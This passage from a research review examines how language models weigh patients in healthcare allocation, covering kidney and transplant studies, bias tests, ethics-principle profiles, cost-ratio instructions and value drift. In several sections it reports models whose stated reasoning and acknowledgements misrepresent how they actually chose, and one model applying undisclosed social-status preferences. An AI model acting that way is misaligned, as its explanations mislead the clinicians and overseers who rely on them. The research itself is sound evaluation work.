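Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in almost every kind of case, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information", or with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, made little difference.

The researchers consider this decisiveness a fault because it hides reasonable disagreement. That is a fair criticism of a system meant to represent the public, but one meant to apply a public rule should give the same answer every time. The danger for a hospital is that a model may apply an unauthorised weight to every patient just as consistently.

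### Training on human choices

The same team tested whether a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning, could bring models' choices closer to people's. The method trained a small set of added numbers and left the original model unchanged. The data came from 132 people who had each decided 40 kidney cases. The models trained on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and then had to predict that person's last ten.

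| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Before, with coin flip allowed | After, with coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than chance, which would be right half the time. Fine-tuning made them choose the lighter drinker more often and the patient with fewer dependants less often, as people did. The decision tree in the last row is a simple flow chart of questions about the patients, built from the same data. It did about as well as the best language model, which suggests that the language models' other training added little here.

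Fine-tuning taught the models to flip a coin roughly as often as people do, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models didn't flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

The gains are still large for so few examples, which shows that a model's priorities can change quickly. But the training target was a set of survey answers, so a higher score means closer agreement with 132 members of the public, not necessarily with a published rule.

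### Blame without a penalty

A patient's drinking can matter because it makes a transplant less likely to succeed or because people blame the patient for it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) isolated blame by using pairs of patients who were identical except that one had a harmful habit, such as smoking, heavy drinking or drug use. The scenario made the medical effects of the habit equal, so the patients differed only in responsibility. The study tested 12 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, both released in spring 2026. It ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

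People and models gave almost the same average ratings for patients' responsibility for their habits, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, but differed on who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient and the rest chose at random. Models with reasoning chose the patient without the habit 9.4% of the time, and models without reasoning did so 24.7% of the time. Most of the models' other answers were for a random draw.

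The models also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Most of the written reasoning from models that blamed the patient but still drew lots mentioned the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with it about a fifth of the time.

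Whether the patient knew the risk also affected models' choices more than people's. When the patient knew that the habit was dangerous, models without reasoning chose the other patient 37.4% of the time. This fell to 12.6% when the patient could not have known. People's answers hardly changed.

These random draws seem to contradict the earlier kidney study, in which models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried the phrase "flip a coin" in their own scenario and still got random draws, so the wording does not explain the difference. A better explanation is that the two patients in their scenario had equal medical prospects. If so, the models in the earlier study may have favoured light drinkers partly because they expected those patients to do better. But this is not certain, because the two studies tested different models.

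The gap between models and people is also a poor measure of how faithfully a model follows a public rule. NICE's numerical weights depend on health and don't include blame, so a model that draws lots between patients with equal prospects is closer to NICE's rule than most of the people surveyed. The 67.6% figure is based on people's first answers, and many people in the 1999 Yorkshire study changed their first answers after discussion.

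That holds only if the patients' prospects are equal. If smoking lowers the QALYs a patient would gain from an operation, a rule based on QALYs gives the other patient priority, so drawing lots would break it. The researchers came close to this case in their hip replacement scenario, where they stated that smoking complicates recovery from surgery. Models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant. One version of Claude Haiku went from drawing lots in every kidney and lung case to choosing the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases.

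### When only social details differ

When a model has to choose between patients with equal clinical claims, it may use other details about them to decide. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested this in October 2025 on the version of GPT-5 then used for chat, which OpenAI has since replaced. They told the model that two patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and made it pick one for a scarce service such as a fast-track appointment. They varied eight details, including race, occupation and whether the patient donated to the hospital. The model made 30,618 such choices.

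Wealth and connections counted against patients. Taking the average over both orders of presentation, the model's estimated chance of choosing each patient was:

| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of the hospital's leaders | No connection | 30.6% |
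| High-status professional | Hourly service worker | 30.5% |

The order of the two patient descriptions affected the model's choice about as much as almost any detail in them. The model chose the patient described first in 76.6% of all comparisons, and in 87.4% of those for one of the seven services.

These percentages can't serve as equity weights, because when everything else is equal, even the slightest preference can decide the choice. A perfectly consistent model that counted a Black patient's QALYs at 1.01 times a white patient's would choose the Black patient every time, and so would one that counted them at 10 times. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to increase the white patient's gain and see when each model's choice changed.

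The results show the model using considerations that no public rule authorised. Some of these have respectable support, since distributional cost-effectiveness analysis also gives extra weight to disadvantaged groups. Gandhi and Balas accept that people could judge the pattern differently under different ethical frameworks, and object mainly that the model applied it without disclosure. NICE has published no weight for race or occupation, so a system following its rule would need another tie-breaker, such as a lottery or waiting time.

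### How models compare with doctors

Doctors rarely face two patients who differ in a single detail. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test made of 50 more detailed dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their wishes. Each case offers two recommendations that a reasonable doctor could make. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Twenty-five American doctors answered each remaining case once, and 12 models answered each one ten times. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded.

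VALUEPRISM estimates how much each doctor or model cares about four principles of medical ethics. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods). For every case, a recommendation scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second recommendation's score from the first's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2 for each principle. The method then assumes that:

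log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that chose the first recommendation. The letters stand for the four principles, and the weights, w, are those that best reproduce a model's choices across all 50 cases.

Suppose a model has weights of 0.6 for autonomy, 0.3 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice. In one case, the first recommendation promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and the second does the opposite. Δ is 2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, so the log-odds of choosing the first recommendation are (0.3 × 2) − (0.6 × 2) = −0.6, and the model should choose it about 35% of the time.

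A final step turns the weights into percentages that add up to 100:

share of a principle = exp(w ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(w ÷ T) over all four principles

The researchers set T at 0.262, the value that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. In the example, autonomy gets 59%, beneficence 19%, nonmaleficence 13% and justice 9%. Autonomy's weight is twice that of beneficence, but its share is three times as large. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing decision-makers, but misleading if read as the rate at which a decision-maker would trade one principle for another.

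The models were far more consistent than the doctors as a group. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the doctors, but the models were no less decisive in those cases than in the others. Asking the same question again changed 3% of the models' answers on average, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the ethical content changed 23%.

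The models' explanations looked more balanced than their choices. On average, the explanations mentioned about 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally, but the recommendations that followed hardly varied. A doctor who read one explanation might reasonably think the model had nearly made the opposite recommendation.

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the doctors' combined profile than 95% of individual doctors were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors combined. A different statistical method identified the same four and several more.

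Falling within the doctors' range is an easy test to pass. Each doctor answered each case only once, so the individual profiles are rough, and the method could distinguish only 11 of the 25 doctors from someone who weighted all four principles equally. Some of the spread between doctors is probably noise, which widens the range. A model that resembles one unusual doctor can also still be a concern, because that doctor sees a limited number of patients and the model may advise a whole health system.

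The profiles also depend on who scores the cases. When eight physicians rescored them, the models closest to the doctors and three of the furthest kept their places. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same full order of principles. Chandak and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the comparison with doctors than in any model's ranking of the principles.

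### Equal shares or the most health

Several of the same researchers also tested models on rare diseases, where one treatment can cost millions. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 cases to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which now have successors. Each case set two of the four principles against each other, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The study did not compare the models' answers with people's, and GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, so its biases may have shaped what they present as a dilemma.

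A principle's win rate is the share of the cases involving it in which the model chose the action that served it. Justice had the highest win rate in all 11 models, from 57% for Qwen3 14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3. In VALUEPRISM, by contrast, models differed from each other about as much as doctors did.

Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds and found that most of the models' justice choices served "equality", which they describe as equal distribution of resources. Fewer served need. They conclude that models respond too little to how ill a patient is.

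*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (2026), by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, seems to contradict this. When several leading models were told to divide resources fairly, they tended to raise total welfare instead of sharing benefits equally. Suppose one division gives two people benefits of 5 and 5, and another gives them 9 and 3. In the standard terms set out in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), the first division is better by equitability, which compares how much each person benefits, and by maximin, which compares the benefit to the worst-off person. The second is better by utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the benefits.

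Much of the conflict probably comes from the word "equality". In the rare-disease study, a case counts as being about equality if the issue is whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. An economist would call that a question about opportunity cost. Suppose a £2 million treatment would give one child 20 QALYs, at £100,000 each. At £25,000 per QALY, the same money would buy 80 QALYs for other patients. A model that refuses the treatment is scored as favouring equality, but refusing also produces the most health in total.

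NICE might approve that treatment if the disease were rare enough. Its limit for ultra-rare diseases starts at £100,000 per QALY, and a treatment that adds 20 QALYs gets a weight of 2, which in effect raises the limit to £200,000. The model's refusal could therefore maximise health, count as equality in the study and still go against the public rule.

The tasks also differ, because a model that divides goods between people can choose any split, while a model in the rare-disease study chose between two clinical actions and had no budget to share out. Small changes in presentation can also have large effects. In games where one player divides a sum of money, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits, more strongly than people do. When the researchers hid the social setting, the models moved towards the largest payoff. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested allocations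 in which everyone got at least a proportional share. Phi-4 judged all of them fair at first, but only 3% of them fair after the researchers gave it a selfish persona.

In the rare-disease cases, choices varied most with who was deciding. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the principle chosen had an association of 0.50 with the decision-maker and 0.07 with the model answering. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was.

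The researchers sorted finished cases by the roles that appeared in them, and those cases also differed in other ways. This makes the evidence weaker than an experiment that changed only the decision-maker in a case. Of the 357 answers they used to analyse justice, 324 came from cases with a committee, so the study can't show that putting a committee in charge makes a model favour justice.

It may be right for a model's priorities to depend partly on who is deciding. Giving more weight to a patient's wishes when the patient is deciding fits the way the NHS divides work between committees and doctors. But it would be a serious fault if a model gave a manager and a doctor different answers about whether the NHS funds a drug.

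### Why none of these results is a weight in QALYs

No published study appears to have measured a language model's weights in QALYs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, measuring how a model trades income against length of life. The researchers wrote pairs of life stories that differed in income, age at death and other details, and asked 2,907 Americans which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded.

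GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Dividing its response to longevity by its response to income gives the value it placed on a longer life. This value was about 45% higher than people's when the model answered directly, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 127% higher than people's when it reasoned first. The model's value was therefore about 57% higher when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. The same increase would raise a threshold of £25,000 per QALY to about £39,000.

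These choices were about one's own life, so they do not show how the model would trade one patient's health against another's. A person's willingness to give up income for a longer life is also a different quantity from λ, which should reflect the care that other patients lose.

Other studies measure trade-offs in different units. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, asked five commercial models to judge how well people with type 1 diabetes were controlling their blood glucose. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones with an index that doctors had helped to design, but disagreement remained over how bad mildly low and mildly high readings are. A model could likewise match NICE's severity weights on average but get the steps between the bands wrong. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses each model's triage decisions to infer the relative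 weight it gives to false alarms and missed emergencies. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), the aim with the largest weight was life years gained, at 0.37 out of a total of 1, but the weights came from members of the community.

What the main studies lack is a health gain that varies by a known amount between patients:

| Study | People compared with the models | Health gain in the cases |
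|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Members of the public | Mostly unstated, with expected years in some cases |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Members of the public | Effects of the habit made equal |
| Gandhi and Balas | None | Identical for both patients |
| VALUEPRISM | 25 doctors | Described in words |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Described in words |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | 2,907 Americans | Years of one's own life, set against income |

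Without such amounts, nobody can calculate a rate to compare with NICE's threshold or its weights of 1.2 and 1.7. Severity is the largest gap, because NICE has published weights for it but none of these studies varies a patient's QALY shortfall. This gap could soon matter beyond drug funding. Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, all at NICE, have examined whether the severity modifier could apply to clinical guidelines, which address the kind of question a doctor might put to a language model.

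The studies can still reveal some departures from a public rule. If a rule gives race and occupation no weight, a model that chooses between otherwise equal patients on those grounds breaks the rule, however small its preference. A model whose choice depends on which patient is listed first is not applying any rule about health. Passing these tests proves much less than failing them, because a model could choose at random between patients with equal prospects, ignore blame, race and wealth, and still give a severely ill patient's QALYs a weight of 1, 1.7 or 5.

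## Whether a model applies the trade-off it is told to apply

The simplest way to make a language model follow a public rule is to write the rule into its instructions. NICE's severity table fits in a few lines, and a hospital could place them at the start of every request. This costs almost nothing, and the hospital can replace the text whenever NICE changes the weights. It works only if four things are true:

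- The model has the right rule, with every number it needs, and does not fill gaps with guesses.
- It can accurately state the rule and the trade-off it is making.
- It represents the rule internally while it works on a case.
- The rule moves its decisions in the right direction and by the right amount.

Only the last of these directly affects patients. A model could state the weight of 1.7 correctly and still recommend the same thing it would have recommended without it.

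### An early test on triage

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) is an early attempt to measure how far guidance changes a model's choices. Kohane, a physician at Harvard, decided which patient in each of 200 pairs of invented patients should get a doctor's only free appointment the next day. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since replaced, judged the same 200 pairs three times, then repeated the task after reading his decisions on 100 other pairs.

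Kohane measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with him from 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered Gemini's from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude's from 0.17 to 0.05. He combined this change with a measure of consistency in the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C after − C before) + w × (P after − P before)

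C is the model's agreement with the clinician, P is the agreement among its repeated runs, and w sets how much consistency counts. Kohane set w to 1.

Kohane also told the models to choose whichever patient stood to gain more QALYs. GPT-4o's agreement with him fell to 0.09, yet its ACI was 1.07, the highest in the study, because its three runs had become identical. A model can therefore score well on the index by moving consistently away from its target. The low agreement does not prove that the models ignored the instruction, because Kohane compared their answers with his own earlier choices, not with the QALYs each patient would gain. He points out that a one-day delay hardly changes anybody's QALYs.

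Kohane also tried an easier task, with patients from three groups of increasing seriousness, and Claude agreed with him perfectly. He then changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain came first. Claude's agreement with the new rule was 0.31, and it stayed there after Claude read examples of the rule in use. A model can match a rule just because it would have made the same decisions anyway. To find out whether it follows instructions, a tester has to change the instruction and see whether the decisions change too.

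### The diabetes experiment

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a study led from Johns Hopkins University and dated September. They used a public dataset of 768 women that records eight facts about each, such as age and blood glucose, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. Four models had to label each woman's risk with a single word, HIGH or LOW. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Anyone can download all four and examine their internal activity.

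The instructions stated how bad missing a future case was compared with a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three equivalent wordings. If a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, Pauker and Kassirer's formula puts the cut-off at 1 ÷ (1 + r). Raising r from 2 to 20 lowers the cut-off from 33% to 5%, so more women should be labelled HIGH. Lowering r from 1/2 to 1/20 raises the cut-off from 67% to 95%, so fewer should be.

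Many women's labels would stay the same even if a model were responding correctly, because their risk is far from the cut-off. The researchers therefore measured the model's log-odds of answering HIGH rather than LOW, which can reveal a shift too small to change the label.

The mirror test compares a twofold penalty with a twentyfold one, first for missed cases and then for false alarms. A model passes with a given wording if, for most women, its log-odds move towards HIGH in the first comparison and towards LOW in the second. Both shifts are required because a model that only reacted to the larger number would move the same way each time.

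The coherence test uses all five unequal ratios on each side. For each woman, it calculates a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the stated costs and the model's log-odds. The correlation should be positive on both sides. This catches a model that responds correctly to 2 and 20 but erratically to the values between them.

Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the original wording passed both tests. The table gives the percentage of women whose log-odds moved in the right direction in the mirror test, first when missed cases were given more weight and then when false alarms were.

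| Model | Original wording | "Times as costly" | "Fold more serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 and 78.6 | 62.4 and 48.7 | 19.8 and 97.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.4 and 85.8 | 74.1 and 22.1 | 0.3 and 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7 and 6.4 | 93.6 and 15.1 | 77.9 and 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.9 and 10.7 | 78.8 and 40.8 | 7.6 and 96.5 |

With the original wording, a larger number pushed both small models towards HIGH, whichever mistake the number described. The worst result came from Qwen 32B with the third wording, "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert". A hospital that raised X to prevent missed diagnoses could have made the model miss more cases. When X rose from 2 to 20, only 2 of the 768 women moved towards HIGH, and the average log-odds of HIGH fell by 1.45, enough to lower a 50% chance of HIGH to 19%.

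In the coherence test, the two successful combinations ordered the costs correctly on both sides for 78% of women (Llama 70B) and 85% (Qwen 32B). None of the other ten exceeded 38%.

The count of two depends partly on the numbers compared. With a tenfold cost instead of a twentyfold one, Llama 70B passes the mirror test in all three wordings, though in one of them by only a few women.

### What the models represented internally

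Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal activity reflected which mistake they had been told was worse. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity at each stage of its calculation. In every model, a probe could identify whether the instructions treated missed cases or false alarms as worse. Other probes could rank the women by their actual risk of diabetes about as well as conventional prediction software does.

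The first finding is partly trivial, because the early stages of a model mostly represent the words in its input, and the two kinds of instruction use different words. But information about which mistake was worse was still readable where the decision was beginning to form, so these models did not fail simply because that information had been lost.

The models' internal activity showed much less clearly how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. If a model represented the size of each cost properly, raising the cost of missed cases and raising the cost of false alarms should have changed its internal activity in opposite ways. In Llama 70B, the two increases had mostly the same effect, with a shared component making up 68% to 94% of the response. The activity seems to have reflected a bigger number more than a bigger cost for a particular mistake. Probes show only that information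 is present, and the study did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed, so it cannot establish what caused the failure.

### Default cut-offs

Without instructions on how serious each kind of mistake was, all four models tended to answer HIGH. Llama 8B flagged 88% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% of those who did not, and Qwen 7B flagged 98% and 72%. Adding a sentence that the two mistakes were equally serious made every model answer LOW more often. The models may have treated missed cases as worse than false alarms by default, or any mention of how serious the mistakes were may have made them more cautious about answering HIGH.

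Other systems have very different defaults. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reanalyses a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. In that test, ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of other patients. On the same cases, other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of other patients. All the models tested were good at ranking patients by urgency, so most of the difference probably came from their different cut-offs for referral.

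### Newer models

The diabetes result may not hold for the best current systems, because the four models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning step by step, and the study used one dataset. The question may also have led the models to fail. A woman's risk of diabetes does not depend on how harmful it would be to miss it, so a model that ignored that harm and reported her risk was arguably answering correctly. Liu and colleagues plan to test explicit decisions about whether to act, and models that reason before answering.

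*High-Stakes Decisions* comes close to that test. It evaluates six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 versions of triage cases written by doctors. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to hospital. They compared the two sets of answers to estimate each model's cut-off probability, and from that the ratio of the weights its decisions gave to the two kinds of error. They then stated seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the implied ratio changed to match.

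With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio when reasoning was off or minimal. Both Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

This is much better than the diabetes result, but the instructions also gave more help. They set out the cost of each mistake, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked it to minimise the expected cost. Giving the model the cut-off instead of the costs worked about as well. The researchers did not test several equivalent wordings of the costs, a test that the larger models in the diabetes experiment failed.

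A model that reasons may still misapply the trade-off it is told to apply. An earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gave models four diagnosis tasks in which they could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Stating the costs usually moved the choices of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. In a minority of cases the choices moved the wrong way, most often with DeepSeek-R1, which is a reasoning model. Giving a model an accurate probability of illness also made it behave as if deferring had become more costly, when it should have corrected only the model's estimate of the facts.

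Hospitals that must keep patient records on their own computers may have to use small models, which are weaker. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on cases from 20 datasets, in medicine and other fields. Each model gave a probability and a decision in the same answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of the decisions did not follow from the model's own probability and the stated trade-off. Asking for reasoning cut this share to between 5% and 8% in three of the models. Extra training reduced it further, to under 2% in the best three, when new cases presented the trade-off in a familiar form. When the trade-off took an unfamiliar form, such as a choice between a certain payment and a risky one, some of the trained models did worse than before training.

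The same team removed one or both costs from half the cases and put irrelevant details in their place. The right response was to name what was missing and make no decision. Before training, and without reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. This weakness is serious for anyone who writes a rule into instructions, because a severity weight cannot be calculated without a value set and a discount rate, and a small model that never received them might recommend a patient anyway. After training to give short answers, five of the six models identified the missing information at least 93% of the time.

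### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. The two often differ, so a hospital cannot rely on asking a model what trade-off it used.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked their models what costs they assigned to each mistake and to deferring. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs predicted only 24% of its decisions, while random guessing between the three options would have matched about a third. Costs estimated from its choices fitted 82% of them. With high reasoning, the reported costs predicted 58% of decisions and the estimated costs fitted 75%. A model's description of how it weighs these costs is therefore poor evidence of how it actually weighs them.

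The same gap appears when the instruction comes from a patient. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one heart case and one cancer case. He added a sentence about what the patient wanted, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. But on a five-point scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the scale's full range. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7%, which does not match its own figures.)

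That measure understates how responsive the models were. A model whose usual recommendation scores 2 can move down by only one point, and some wishes, such as wanting to make the decision oneself, aren't obviously connected to aggressive treatment. When the expected direction was clear, the models moved that way between 63% (Gemini) and 100% (DeepSeek-R1) of the time.

Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using the heart case. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the shift. Making it score each treatment against those values raised the number of correct shifts from four out of eight to five. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the models' own ratings of how aggressive their recommendations were. The study's best-supported finding is that models that shifted the wrong way gave the acknowledgements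 just as reliably as those that shifted the right way.

Instructions may also work less well as the number of values grows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then put each model's ranking into its instructions. A few models made choices closer to their ranking, but many, including every Claude model tested, moved further from it. Earlier work cited in the paper found that instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

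Some of this gap comes from the way researchers measure it. When models could answer "depends" while ranking their values, the correlation between one Llama model's ranking and its later choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than the next. NICE's severity rule may be easier to follow because it has fewer parts and gives exact numbers, but any such advantage shrinks when a hospital adds waiting time, inequality and caring duties to it.

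It can be acceptable for a model's choices to differ from its judgements. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested blamed patients for their habits but still chose to draw lots, and NICE's weights also ignore blame. Extended reasoning made most model families hold patients more responsible, but it did not make them more likely to act on that judgement. For a hospital, what matters is whether the model's choices follow the published rule, regardless of how the model describes either.

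### How far to trust an instruction

A capable model that reasons before it answers usually adjusts its choices in the right direction when the choice is simple, the instructions state every cost, and the costs differ greatly. This makes a written instruction better than relying on an unknown default. But it is not enough for NICE's severity weights, which are much closer together than the ratios in the triage study. The nearest two ratios in that study differed by a factor of two, while NICE's weights of 1.2 and 1.7 differ by a factor of only about 1.4. A model that responded half as strongly as it should on a logarithmic scale would turn a weight of 1.7 into about 1.3. Using a separate calculator for the arithmetic would avoid some of these errors.

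The model would deserve more trust if it applied the actual weights correctly, treating 10 QALYs for the most severely ill group as equal to about 17 for patients with no extra weight. It should do so across many equivalent wordings that all name the same decision-maker, since who is named may also affect its choices. The tester should then replace the weight of 1.7 with an invented weight of 1.4. The model should now prefer 10 QALYs for the severely ill group to 13 for the others, but not to 15. If it still chose as though the weight were 1.7, its earlier success would show only that it already favoured the severely ill by about the right amount.

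A bad result could also give hospitals less reason to trust written instructions than they have now. If a current reasoning model reversed direction when someone reworded the costs, as Qwen 32B did, a hospital could not rely on an instruction even to shift decisions in the right direction.

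## Value drift: when the system changes or the public rule does

A system that applies NICE's severity weight correctly today may not do so next year, because its developer may release a new version, the patient population may change, or NICE may publish different numbers. Value drift is a growing gap between a system's implied weights and the public rule. One simple measure is the system's implied threshold divided by the official one. If that ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, the system has started rejecting care that the rule would fund.

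Value drift can happen while every prediction stays accurate. This makes it different from a loss of accuracy, where, for example, only 12% of the patients a model rates at a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. For the £600 treatment described earlier, which adds 0.2 QALYs for people with the disease and reduces QALYs by 0.01 for people without it, a cut-off of 0.19 implies a threshold of about £20,000 per QALY. Suppose that over ten years the patients become frailer, so that those with the disease gain only 0.15 QALYs. The software may still predict the disease just as accurately, but the same cut-off now implies a threshold of about £29,000 per QALY.

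Drift has five main causes, and each leaves different traces.

| What changes | What an observer sees | How to tell it from lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | The same patients get different advice from a particular date | Run both versions on the same cases. If the forecasts agree but the choices differ, the weights have moved |
| Analysts re-estimate the parameters | The formula looks the same, but whole groups move up or down the list | Check the new forecasts against outcomes, then look for settings that outcomes can't check |
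| The patients change | Advice or results shift gradually, with no release to explain it | Check the benefit and harm of treatment as well as the predicted risks |
| Users adapt to the advice | Entries that staff control change, or staff overrule the system less often | Compare those entries with measures that staff can't easily influence, such as blood results |
| The public rule moves | The system's output stays the same | Accuracy stays the same too, so only a comparison with the new rule reveals the gap |

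Adaptation by users is the hardest of these to prove. American transplant centres began using temporary heart pumps much more often after a 2018 rule gave higher priority to patients who had them. Some of those patients may have needed the pumps anyway, and some doctors may have chosen pumps partly to raise their patients' priority. No published study appears to have measured this kind of adaptation to AI systems that ration care.

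### Eight days in September 2019

The UK's liver scheme has one of the better public records of how allocation software changes in use. New rules for offering kidneys and pancreases took effect on 11 September 2019. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the software release that introduced them also made an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients the software identified as candidates for a liver. The change was gone by 19 September.

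At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from brain-dead donors would have become available in those eight days, far too few to show in the yearly figures for deaths on the waiting list. A check of the survival predictions would probably also have missed the fault, because the fault affected which patients the software named. The better test is to run new software on last week's donors before release and compare the names.

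Nobody with authority over liver allocation had chosen the change, so the obvious response was to remove it, but what to do for patients whom an error has already helped or harmed is less obvious. *Correction Made to Automated Approval Process for Certain HCC Exception Candidates*, from the US national transplant network (OPTN), describes such a case. OPTN's software had wrongly given 30 people waiting for livers an automatic priority score. In October 2023, OPTN's executive committee let them keep the scores until they were due to expire. This protected them from suddenly losing priority and somewhat disadvantaged the people behind them, but a named committee made the decision and published it.

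### Re-estimating the liver score

The Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients by the days of life a liver should add within five years. Its models date from 2014 and used patient records from 2006 to 2012. The Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant, agreed to update the numbers regularly. In November 2019, the group also agreed to review access for patients with liver cancer, after the scheme's monitoring committee raised concerns about how rarely offers named a patient with the disease.

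NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) reports the first attempt to recalculate the scores. Records from 2010 to 2016 contained almost twice as many cancer patients as the original data, and people with most liver diseases were surviving longer on the waiting list. A working group found that the recalculated scores agreed with clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for the others. The statisticians suspected that the model now predicted longer survival without a transplant for non-cancer patients because fewer people were dying on the list.

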